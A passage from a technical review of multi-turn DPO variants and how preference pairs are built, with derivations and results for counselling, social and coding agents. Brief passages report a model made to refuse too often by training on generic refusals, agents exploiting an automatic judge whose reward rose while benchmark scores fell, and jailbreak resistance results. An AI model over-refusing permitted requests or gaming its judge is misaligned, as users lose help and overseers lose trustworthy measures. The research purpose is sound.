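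M-DPO's margin has no term for luck, and the opening question cancels because it is the same in both sessions, so the loss attributes the whole gap to the later responses. Fitting a gap of 0.8 with $\beta$ at 0.1 would require training to increase the probability of the later response in the lucky session, relative to the one in the unlucky session, by a factor of about 3,000. More data only partly corrects this. Luck averages to zero over all the sessions that could follow a response, but the sessions that win comparisons tend to be the lucky ones. Most histories beyond the first few turns also occur only once in a dataset, so the dataset doesn't show whether a different response would have done just as well.

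Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the sum of the variances from each user reply. If every reply adds about the same variance, quadrupling the number of replies roughly doubles this bound. They state that their loss is biased for chats with a person or another language model. To correct this, they propose training a separate network to estimate $V$, using it to estimate the luck term, and including that estimate in the margin. This would bring back a learned model of how well the conversation is going, which DPO had made unnecessary, and they acknowledge that the method would then be hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning. They leave this remedy for future work.

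### DMPO's occupancy measure and length normalisation

Shi and colleagues changed what the KL penalty applies to. Instead of comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's at each history, they compared how often each model arrives at a given history and gives a given response. This frequency is the state-action occupancy measure:

$$d^\pi(x,y) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, P(x_t = x,\, y_t = y \mid \pi)$$

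The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later turns count for less. Once an agent trained by imitation makes a mistake, it faces histories that the demonstrations never covered and makes further mistakes. This problem motivated a penalty on occupancy, which favours responses that lead back to familiar histories.

The occupancy measure is a single distribution over all combinations of history and response, so it has a single partition function $Z$. The reward for one response is

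$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(x,y)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x,y)} + \beta \log Z$$

A session's score is the discounted sum of these rewards. The unknown $\beta \log Z$ appears once for every response, so it does not cancel between sessions of unequal length. Shi and colleagues therefore divided each session's sum by the total of its discount weights. This step, called length normalisation, leaves exactly one $\beta \log Z$ in every session, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

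The decreasing weights come from the occupancy ratio. To reach the third response, the agent must already have given the first two, so the log of the ratio at position $t$ is $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_t$. The first response therefore enters the session's score at every position, and the last enters only once. Collecting the terms gives

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1} - \gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

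For a session with five agent responses, the weights are as follows.

| Loss | 1st response | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At least one version of Shi and colleagues' paper omits a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ from the weight, and Ma and colleagues repeat that form. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints the weight in full. The factor makes DMPO reduce to single-turn DPO on the first response as $\gamma$ approaches zero, as Shi and colleagues intended. If it is omitted, all the weights approach 1 instead.

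The derivation is still not exact. A response late in a session can occur only if the conversation has reached the history before it, so the policy cannot set the frequency of every combination of history and response independently, and the ideal occupancy measure may be unattainable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their loss a good approximation. Length normalisation also assumes that people judge a session by the weighted average quality of its responses rather than by the total.

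Both groups tested their methods on agents that act in software environments. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first imitated expert sessions, then attempted the same tasks. Each preference pair contained an expert session and one of the agent's own, and the one with the higher score was treated as better. Training on these pairs raised the average score on simulated science experiments from 67.4 to 73.8 out of 100 for familiar task variations and from 53.0 to 65.0 for new ones. On a simulated shopping website, the average rose from 63.1 to 67.4.

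DMPO's improvement on ETO was much smaller. In Shi and colleagues' main comparison, DMPO scored 0.701 out of 1 on the shopping task against ETO's 0.698, and 0.617 against 0.611 on new science tasks. Its only clear gain was on familiar science tasks, where it scored 0.724 against 0.685. When the worse sessions were full of repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat the equally weighted loss in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by a small amount, but lost both comparisons on familiar household tasks.

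The results support reducing the weight of late responses when the rejected sessions are noisy. Small values of $\gamma$ worked best with noisy sessions, while larger values worked best with clean ones. Performance with the equally weighted loss also fell rapidly as the noisy rejected sessions became longer, while performance with DMPO held steady.

DMPO is still in use. Peng and colleagues applied it to a four-billion-parameter command-line agent. They ran the agent twice in each of 602 synthetic environments and paired the two runs when they passed different shares of the automatic checks. Training on these pairs improved the fine-tuned agent on the harder two of three benchmarks.

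### Does SDPO's derivation hold?

Ma and colleagues raised two practical objections to session-level pairs. First, the pairs mark every response in the worse session as bad, including greetings and harmless remarks. Second, when both sessions start from scratch, the other speaker has so much freedom that the better score may again be due to luck, reflecting that speaker's behaviour rather than the agent's. SDPO therefore keeps the history up to the faulty response, samples new continuations from there and trains on a short segment.

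They also wanted a sounder derivation than DMPO's. They started from the same occupancy measure but took an equal number of responses from each session. Each side then has the same number of $\beta \log Z$ terms, so these cancel without length normalisation. In the last step, they replaced the occupancy ratios with the policy's log-ratios, which gave all $n$ responses equal weight.

That last step does not follow. The occupancy ratio at a turn is a product over every response up to that turn. The responses before the segment are identical in both sessions and cancel, but those inside it accumulate. In a segment with three agent responses, the logs of the three ratios are $\delta_e$, then $\delta_e + \delta_{e+1}$, then $\delta_e + \delta_{e+1} + \delta_{e+2}$, which add up to $3\delta_e + 2\delta_{e+1} + \delta_{e+2}$. In general, the premises lead to

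$$m = \beta \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} (n-j)\,\big(\delta_{e+j}^w - \delta_{e+j}^l\big)$$

This puts more weight on early responses, as DMPO does, but SDPO's actual loss weights all responses equally. SDPO also has the same problem as DMPO, that the ideal occupancy measure may be unattainable.

The justification for equal weights comes from M-DPO. If the other speaker is predictable, the values of the intermediate histories cancel, and the sum of log-ratios over a segment reflects how much the conversation improved from the start of the segment to its end. Equal weights are then correct as long as the preference reflects how well each conversation is going when the segment ends. This holds even if the segments differ in length.

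Ma and colleagues also argue that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the session's score. But the discount in the occupancy measure is the same for the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in their ratio. Whether people's preferences follow a discounted or an undiscounted sum is an empirical question.

The wrong weights probably made little difference in practice. In SDPO's dataset, 89% of segments have a length of three. The lengths appear to count both speakers' messages, since all are odd and every segment must begin and end with the agent. A typical segment therefore contains only two agent responses, for which the derivation gives weights of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 1.

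### SDPO on social tasks

Ma and colleagues tested all these losses on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations, such as negotiations, in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how far the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the conversation affected the characters' relationship, from −5 to 5. The team chose these two ratings because they agree closely with human ratings. Training and test scenarios did not overlap.

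The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It first learned by imitation from conversations by GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The team then built the preference pairs as follows:

1. The agent talked with a copy of itself or with GPT-4o. Any session with a goal rating below 7 became a candidate for the worse session.
2. GPT-4o located a faulty response, defined as one that mattered for the goal and left room for improvement in the goal or the relationship.
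3. The agent replayed the conversation five times from just before that response. The best of the five became the better session, provided that it scored higher than the original.
4. GPT-4o selected the part of the better session, starting at the first difference, that explained the higher score. The team then cut a segment of the same length from the worse session.

This produced 1,019 pairs. GPT-4o located nearly four in five of the faults in the first or third message of the conversation. Three of the paper's authors checked 40 pairs and on average judged 68% of the fault locations correct, 27% ambiguous and 5% wrong. Their verdicts on the selected segments were similar. They mostly judged a choice ambiguous when it seemed reasonable but they could not tell whether it was the best one.

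The averages below combine both ratings across three conversation partners: the agent itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The last column covers the tasks labelled hard in SOTOPIA.

| Training | Average, all tasks | Goal, talking with itself | Goal, talking with GPT-4o | Average, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.16 | 7.81 | 7.53 | 3.86 |
| Single-turn DPO | 5.34 | 7.95 | 7.80 | 4.23 |
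| ETO | 5.45 | 8.29 | 8.02 | 4.20 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 8.28 | 8.00 | 4.11 |
| SDPO | 5.63 | 8.56 | 8.13 | 4.44 |

SDPO had the highest average on both sets, and again when the team repeated the main experiment with a Mistral model. The advantage of comparing whole sessions rather than single responses is less certain, because single-turn DPO scored slightly higher than ETO and DMPO on the hard tasks. Training the model further to imitate the better sessions, without any rejected ones, raised the overall average only to 5.17, so the gain depended on contrasting better sessions with worse ones.

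These differences are small, and the team reported only one test run for each method, after finding the scores stable. GPT-4o also located the faults, chose the segments, took part in the conversations and rated them, so an agent trained on its choices may have become better at getting high ratings from GPT-4o in particular. Every form of preference training also made the agent's output longer. When the team stopped conversations after ten turns by the SDPO agent, to make the amount of text more similar across methods, SDPO still scored higher than ETO and DMPO.

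The comparison does not isolate the loss, because ETO and DMPO trained on better sessions sampled from scratch. Those sessions scored higher than SDPO's but produced a weaker agent. Sessions in which a stronger model replaced the agent also scored higher and gave worse results. When each side has the same number of responses, ETO's formula is identical to SDPO's, so SDPO's improvement over ETO must come mainly from which parts of the conversations entered the loss.

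During training, the team also measured how far the policy separated the better segments from the worse ones. Single-turn DPO separated the first responses but had almost no effect on later ones, whereas SDPO separated the segments much more strongly.

### How long should a segment be?

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of turns on each side, using the same pairs of sessions. The scores come from conversations between two copies of the agent.

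| Turns in rejected segment | Turns in chosen segment | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o's selection | Same length | 8.56 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| All after the fault | All after the fault | 8.19 | 3.34 |
| 3 | 1 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Going from one turn to three produced most of the gain, and five turns were no better than three. Letting GPT-4o select the length added a little more, although it selected three turns for about 90% of pairs. Each setting was tested only once, so this small extra gain could be chance.

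Whenever the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one, the trained agent could no longer hold a normal conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute the harm from unequal lengths to the partition function, which does not cancel. But the leftover term is equally large when the chosen segment is longer, and in that case the agent got only somewhat worse. A likelier cause is that the extra rejected response has no chosen response to balance it. Training can keep lowering the loss by making that response less probable, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Most of the response is ordinary, fluent language, so this also damages the agent's other responses. An extra chosen response does less damage because its log-probability cannot rise above zero.

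Ma and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to making the two segments equal in length. The length comes from the better session, so the segment cut from the worse one may include harmless responses or leave out later mistakes.

### Learning from preferences over whole conversations

Session-level preferences can also be used with reinforcement learning instead of a DPO loss, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They argue that raters often cannot judge a turn without knowing what it led to. For example, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a strategy that raises the final price.

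Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), uses a preference model trained beforehand on labelled pairs of conversations. Given two complete conversations, this model estimates the probability that people would prefer one to the other. In each round, the current policy holds two conversations from the same opening, and the preference model compares them. A second network estimates the value of the conversation at each of the agent's turns. Responses that led to a better result than this network predicted become more probable, subject to a KL penalty. The second network learns an average over the other speaker's possible replies, a kind of estimate that M-DPO lacks.

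MTPO also does not use the Bradley-Terry model. Its target is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons once the KL penalty is included. Such a policy exists even if people's preferences are circular. Shani and colleagues proved that MTPO converges to it if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which DPO's derivation also assumes. Their variant MTPO-τ has the same kind of guarantee, but it samples conversations from a blend of the policy and the reference model, which makes them more varied.

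The main experiment used a new task, Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student and has to discover how the student prefers to learn, such as through discussion or hands-on work. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, wrote the original conversations, and smaller models learned both roles from them. Gemini Ultra also labelled the preferences, following written criteria for good teaching. The turn-level baseline used the same kind of labels for pairs of single responses, and the labeller was told to consider each response's effect on the whole conversation.

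The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations. Multi-turn RLHF is ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on whole conversations.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against turn-level RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against turn-level RLHF | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

Preferences over whole conversations helped in both cases, but changing the training signal alone gave the smaller model only a slight advantage. In another baseline, Shani and colleagues played out the conversation after each of two responses and compared the endings. This gave the single-turn method information about each response's consequences, yet a different judge model preferred its conversations to those of the simpler turn-level baseline only 48.5% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest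 that such estimates become biased as training changes the policy, because they describe outcomes under the old one. Fixed DPO pairs have the same weakness.

The second experiment, Car Dealer, gave the agent a measurable goal, which was to sell a car for as much as possible. Reinforcement learning with direct access to the sale price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 with only exact preferences between conversations. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF learned from a preference dataset instead, MTPO scored 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2.

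No people took part in either experiment, and the models were small even for 2024. In Education Dialogue, Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and also judged the results in the table, so those results measure how well each method learned Gemini Ultra's preferences about teaching. Neither experiment included ETO, DMPO or any other DPO loss. The results support judging conversations as a whole, but they do not show how much of the benefit a fixed set of session pairs could provide.

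## Where do the preference pairs come from?

DPO and its multi-turn variants all need pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on the quality of preference pairs, sorts the common ways of making them by whether both responses come from the same source, and whether the label comes from a reward model's scores or from a fixed rule that one source always wins. Pairs built from reference responses usually follow the fixed rule. The developer assumes that an expert or a stronger model has answered better than the agent, and marks that answer as chosen without comparing the two.

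### Pairs built from a reference response

A reference response may be new text or an edited draft. The developer pairs it with the agent's own reply, the unedited draft or a deliberately flawed version. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite a public Intel dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a much weaker Llama model wrote the rejected ones.

The pairs below all answer the client who drinks a few beers after work.

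| How the pair arose | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| A counsellor wrote the chosen response and the agent wrote the rejected one | "A few beers to unwind. What has your wife noticed?" | "Thank you for sharing that! Here are two strategies: keep alcohol out of the house on weekdays, and write down every drink." |
| An expert edited the agent's reply | "It sounds like your wife is worried. What do those beers do for you at the end of the day?" | "It sounds like your wife is worried. You should keep alcohol out of the house on weekdays." |
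| A stronger model wrote a good reply, then spoiled it on purpose | "You see a few beers, and your wife sees a problem. What do you make of that?" | "You see a few beers, but your wife sees the problem. Why are you in denial about it?" |

From the counsellor's pair, the agent could learn to ask before it advises, but it could equally learn to write short sentences, avoid exclamation marks and stop thanking people. If counsellors wrote every chosen response and the agent wrote every rejected one, a policy could reach a low loss just by learning to tell the two authors apart. The agent would then sound like a counsellor but might still give advice too early.

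In the edited pair, both responses open with the same sentence after the same history, so that sentence has the same probability in each and cancels out of the margin. The loss then contrasts only the question with the advice. Editing responses takes an expert's time, and training on pairs this similar can also make the chosen response less probable.

Both responses in the spoiled pair ask a question, so the pair can't teach the agent to ask before giving advice. It could teach the agent not to accuse the client, but that helps only if the agent makes such accusations. Neither response contains the polite, premature advice that this agent actually gives.

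A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows how strongly DPO can pick up differences between authors. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of replies from the source of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of the source of the rejected ones. If the two sources write independently and the policy can represent any distribution, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

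Suppose the counsellor is twice as likely as the agent to write a certain reply. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO multiplies that reply's probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor is the same whether the counsellor favours the reply for its open question or for its punctuation.

If the reference model wrote the rejected responses and $\beta$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the agent becomes a copy of the counsellor. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the agent exaggerates the differences between the counsellor and the reference model. Practical training stops well short of this optimum, but the loss pushes the agent towards it. The theorem does not cover the edited pair, because the expert's version depends on the draft.

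### How good must the chosen response be?

The same paper tested whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the team trained an eight-billion-parameter model on different pairs of these responses. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
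|---|---|---|
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second worst | 34.5% |
| Best | Middle | 34.2% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response added more than ten points, while changing the rejected one changed the score by about three. In another test, the chosen responses stayed fixed and the model generated new rejected responses throughout training. DPO scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, so imitation accounted for most of the benefit.

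On the SOTOPIA social tasks, however, imitating the better sessions added almost nothing, probably because the agent had produced those sessions itself and so had little to learn from copying them.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) explains why a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. Training on a poor chosen response makes the agent more likely to give it, which leaves less probability for all the good replies. If a good response is rejected, the agent becomes less likely to give that reply but still has many other good ones.

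Their remedy replaces the fixed rule with a check. Before each pass through the data, the agent answers every prompt. A reward model scores the agent's answer and the chosen response, and the software discards the pair if the agent's answer scores higher. For example, Anthropic's dataset contains a chosen response that gives "11" as the sum of 7 and 2, which should fail this check once the agent can add. However, the method brings back a separate reward model and can only catch faults which that model can detect.

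### Soothing rewrites of doctors' replies

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, made their pairs from single exchanges on a medical website, where doctors often answer very briefly. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 50,000 of these exchanges. It added fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust to the patient's question, and rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping the medical information. They used the rewritten reply as the chosen response and the doctor's original as the rejected one.

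The team trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on this material and tested it on questions from a second website, rewritten in the same way. Another model scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the answers were. As a rough measure of medical content, the team used the answers' word overlap with the doctors' replies and with the soothing rewrites.

| Model | Emotional tone | Overlap with doctor's reply | Overlap with soothing rewrite |
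|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Original, with a prompt for emotional replies | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |

DPO scored best for tone, but a prompt alone achieved most of that improvement. DPO's replies overlapped less with the doctors' replies than those from fine-tuning did, which is unsurprising because the doctors' replies were the rejected responses. They also overlapped less with the rewrites, even though these were the chosen responses. Tsai and Chen suggest that DPO learns little medical knowledge because both responses in a pair already contain it. This fits the DPO loss, which depends on the difference between the two responses.

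The sample answers illustrate the trade-off. One patient had burning pain in the feet and asked whether nerve damage could be reversed. The fine-tuned model's answer listed neuropathy as a possible cause and recommended a neurologist and a spinal scan. The DPO model's answer offered sympathy, an appointment and unspecified "potential treatments". But fine-tuning did not make the answers reliable. The fine-tuned model's answer to another patient stated that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV.

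The chosen and rejected responses differed in more than how comforting they were. GPT-4o mini wrote all the chosen responses, while doctors wrote all the rejected ones in answer to the original, calmer questions. The experiment therefore cannot separate learning to soothe from learning to write like GPT-4o mini.

### Should the chosen response come from the agent itself?

A stronger model's replies can be worse training material than the agent's own, even when they are better replies. Ma and colleagues tested this with SDPO by changing which model produced the better sessions and which model the agent talked with. The scores are goal ratings out of 10.

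| Source of the better sessions | Conversation partner in the training data | Goal, talking with itself | Goal, talking with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | None | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| GPT-4-turbo | The agent | 8.11 | 7.90 |
| The agent | The agent | 8.42 | 7.96 |
| The agent | GPT-4o | 8.09 | 7.88 |
| The agent | Both | 8.56 | 8.13 |

GPT-4-turbo's sessions were rated higher than the agent's own, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for training on the agent's own sessions. The gap was only 0.06 when the trained agents talked with GPT-4o, and each figure comes from a single test run. The agent had learned to imitate GPT-4-turbo before preference training, so GPT-4-turbo's responses were closer to its own than most outside responses would be.

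The choice of partner made a difference of similar size. Training on data from both partners gave the best results, although that dataset was also larger.

Ma and colleagues observed that GPT-4-turbo's segments were much less probable under the agent than the rejected segments, and they suggest that this gap hurt training. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that the gradient weight can become too small before the policy overcomes a large initial gap. Two samples from the agent itself usually start with much closer probabilities.

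*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with refusals. Developers at the Chinese video company Bilibili wanted a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used refusals from a human-written collection as the chosen responses and the model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones, but this made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. They then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, and training on those avoided both problems.

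Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The human-written refusals had much higher perplexity than the model's own. But they give no figures for the two outcomes, and the refusals also differed in content. In their example, a user asks how to make a computer virus. The human-written refusal is a brief apology that would fit any question, while the model's own explains the harm a virus does and suggests ways to protect a computer. A model that learns the general apology could easily start giving it in reply to harmless questions, regardless of who wrote the apology.

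Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison with six models of seven or eight billion parameters. The source of the pairs made a large difference to safety but almost none to results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) best when both responses came from the model itself and a reward model picked the better one. Results were worst when the chosen response came from a person, GPT-4o or a larger model and the rejected one came from the model itself.

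With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen side, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate chosen from rejected responses. This would be expected if the policy had learned to recognise which model wrote each response. But the pairs built from the model's own responses were also labelled differently. A reward model selected the better response in those pairs, while a fixed rule marked GPT-4o's response as chosen even where it was no safer. When a reward model selected from several models' responses, the results fell in between. The source of the responses and the way they were labelled may therefore both have contributed.

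DPO can make human-written responses less probable even when people wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports this result for every combination of model and dataset in its experiments.

An agent's own samples are also limited to what the agent already does. If 5% of its replies to a given message are open questions, four samples will include at least one about 19% of the time, and sixteen samples about 56% of the time. If the rate is one in a thousand, sixteen samples will nearly always contain none. Li and colleagues' use of a system prompt offers a way around this. The developer could instruct the counselling agent to ask an open question, record the reply, and leave the instruction out of the training history. The reply is less probable than an ordinary sample, but still in the agent's own words.

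Preference pairs can also come from a mix of sources. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, making 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected responses from the model itself, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good. When the chosen responses were poor, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%, so the on-policy data did not make up for their quality.

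### Simulating what follows a response

Whoever writes the candidates, a judge has to decide which is better. A judge that reads one reply at a time may favour the advice about weekday drinking because it looks more complete than a question. The alternative is to continue the conversation from each reply and judge the resulting conversations.

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, applied this idea to motivational interviewing, the counselling method in the beer example. Their procedure works as follows:

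1. At each of its turns, the agent writes several candidate responses to the same history.
2. For each candidate, a simulated patient and the agent continue the conversation for a fixed number of messages, called the look-ahead. With a look-ahead of five, the patient speaks three times and the agent twice.
3. A judge model reads each continued conversation and fills in two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the working relationship. The average of the two results is the candidate's score.
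4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. The software keeps the pair only if their scores differ by at least 0.1.
5. The software adds the chosen response to the main conversation, discards the simulated continuations and asks the patient for a new reply. The process then repeats at the agent's next turn.
6. After a set number of conversations, DPO trains the agent on the collected pairs. The trained agent then generates the pairs for the next round.

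The simulated continuations determine only which response is labelled as preferred. The loss compares two responses to the same history, so the partition function cancels as in ordinary DPO, even if the conversations diverge afterwards. This avoids the difficulty with comparing whole sessions. Each round also uses the current agent's own responses, so the pairs are on-policy when that round's training begins.

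Looking ahead requires generating extra text. For a conversation with twenty agent turns and four candidates per turn, looking ahead five messages requires 400 simulated messages. The finished agent answers without any simulation, so this does not slow it down.

The agent was Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and no earlier instruction training. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played patients who smoked or were obese, using 96 profiles that varied in age, gender, history and willingness to cooperate. The team ran seven rounds of training without look-ahead and seven with a look-ahead of five. Each resulting agent held 96 test conversations, which GPT-3.5 scored with the same two questionnaires.

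| Round | No look-ahead | Look-ahead of five |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 3.66 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| 5 | 3.61 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| 7 | 3.57 | 3.98 |

Without look-ahead, the score peaked at 3.78 in round 4 and ended at 3.57. With look-ahead, it reached 3.98 in round 7. The last agent's scores varied least between conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.74 before training. Its conversations averaged 34.4 turns instead of 43.7.

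### Noise in the scores and in the labels

Baruch and colleagues compared the best agent of each kind and found that the difference of 0.21 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Of the two questionnaires, only the one on the working relationship showed a significant difference. The apparent decline without look-ahead, from 3.78 to 3.57, could also be chance, because it is less than twice the standard error calculated from the published standard deviations.

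The two agents from round 7 are further apart, with a difference of 0.42, more than four times its standard error. The look-ahead agent also led in every earlier round. But the standard error covers only the variation between test conversations. The paper reports one training sequence of each kind, and repeating the training could give a different result. Look-ahead probably helped in this experiment, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

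The labels are noisy for a different reason. Each candidate's score comes from only one simulated future. Suppose the client opens up 60% of the time after the open question and 40% of the time after the advice, and the judge gives 0.9 if the client opens up and 0.1 if not. With one future for each response, the scores tie in 48% of cases, and the filter drops those pairs. The advice is the chosen response in 31% of the remaining pairs. The minimum gap of 0.1 does not remove these pairs, because their scores differ by 0.8 by chance.

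Averaging three futures for each response would cut the share of wrong labels to about 25%. Even with one future, the better response is preferred more often than the worse one. Random errors like these weaken the training signal, but enough data can compensate for them, whereas more data does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Faults of the judge

In the counselling experiment, GPT-3.5 played the patient, labelled the training pairs and scored the finished agents. Baruch and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to exploit any automatic judge, so using one model for several roles is not the main danger. They kept GPT-3.5 fixed throughout, and earlier human assessments had correlated moderately with its scores.

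They are right that a separate patient model would not remove the risk. The greater weakness is that the same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the test. An agent that had learned GPT-3.5's preferences would score well whether or not its counselling had improved. The reward of Baldo and colleagues' counselling agent kept rising while its benchmark score fell, which shows why a separate test matters. Using GPT-3.5 as both patient and judge can add to the problem. If its simulated patients report feeling motivated too readily, it may also be too quick to accept those reports when judging.

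The questionnaire on the working relationship includes the statements "The therapist took charge of the conversation" and "The therapist shared its feelings with me." Motivational interviewing is client-centred, so a higher score on the first statement could reflect worse counselling. Neither questionnaire measures whether the agent asked open questions or whether a patient changed a habit.

Judges can also learn to favour a source. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined models trained to predict which of two descriptions of emotion people would prefer. The descriptions came from seven systems, and a simple classifier could identify the system from the text 99.5% of the time. A predictor that used only the descriptions' lengths and the systems' names scored 65.8, while a trained judge that read the text scored 66.5. When people preferred the description from the system that usually lost,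 the trained judges still chose the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time, making them less accurate than random guessing on those pairs.

A judge with this tendency would approve a reference response simply because a counsellor wrote it, so asking it to check the fixed rule would add little.

Some developers filter their preference pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers sampled several responses from their own model for each prompt and scored them with a larger open model. They kept a pair about helpfulness only if the best score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also discarded any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

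The minimum gap removes close decisions, where random errors are most likely, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, which can also produce large gaps. The length limit addresses one bias, but the developers had to know about it beforehand. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that formatting habits such as bold text could still distinguish two models' responses after the researchers had dealt with length.

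### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues also simulated the future in CollabLLM, but their score relies partly on measured results. For a response $y$ to a history $x$, they define the multiturn-aware reward, which can be written as

$$\text{MR}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J\big]$$

Here $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation, and the average is over these continuations. $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $J$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as engagement. In the document-writing task, $S$ compares the finished document with a target article, so the agent does not have to imitate the target turn by turn. Counselling has no such target, which is why Baruch and colleagues relied entirely on questionnaires.

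In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes code based on several unconfirmed assumptions, and the other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both responses scored zero on the task measure, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With look-ahead, the question scored much higher, because the user's answers led to a correct function. In tests on document writing, agents trained on rewards with look-ahead also did better than agents trained on rewards for the immediate response.

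For training, Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of the conversation for each response, looking two turns ahead, and averaged the results. GPT-4o mini played the user. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each initial pair, so the chosen and rejected responses did not differ in authorship, though neither came from the agent. A second stage of DPO then used responses from the agent itself, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

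| Training | Similarity to target document | Code that passed its tests | Maths problems solved | Interactivity in document writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| None, with a prompt to be proactive | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best-scoring responses | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| DPO on GPT-4o's responses | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
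| Further DPO on the agent's own responses | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Both stages of DPO beat fine-tuning on all four measures, but the gains in task success were small. The second stage solved two more maths problems out of 200. Reinforcement learning with PPO scored higher than DPO on documents (38.5%) and code (14.0%), but lower on maths (13.0%).

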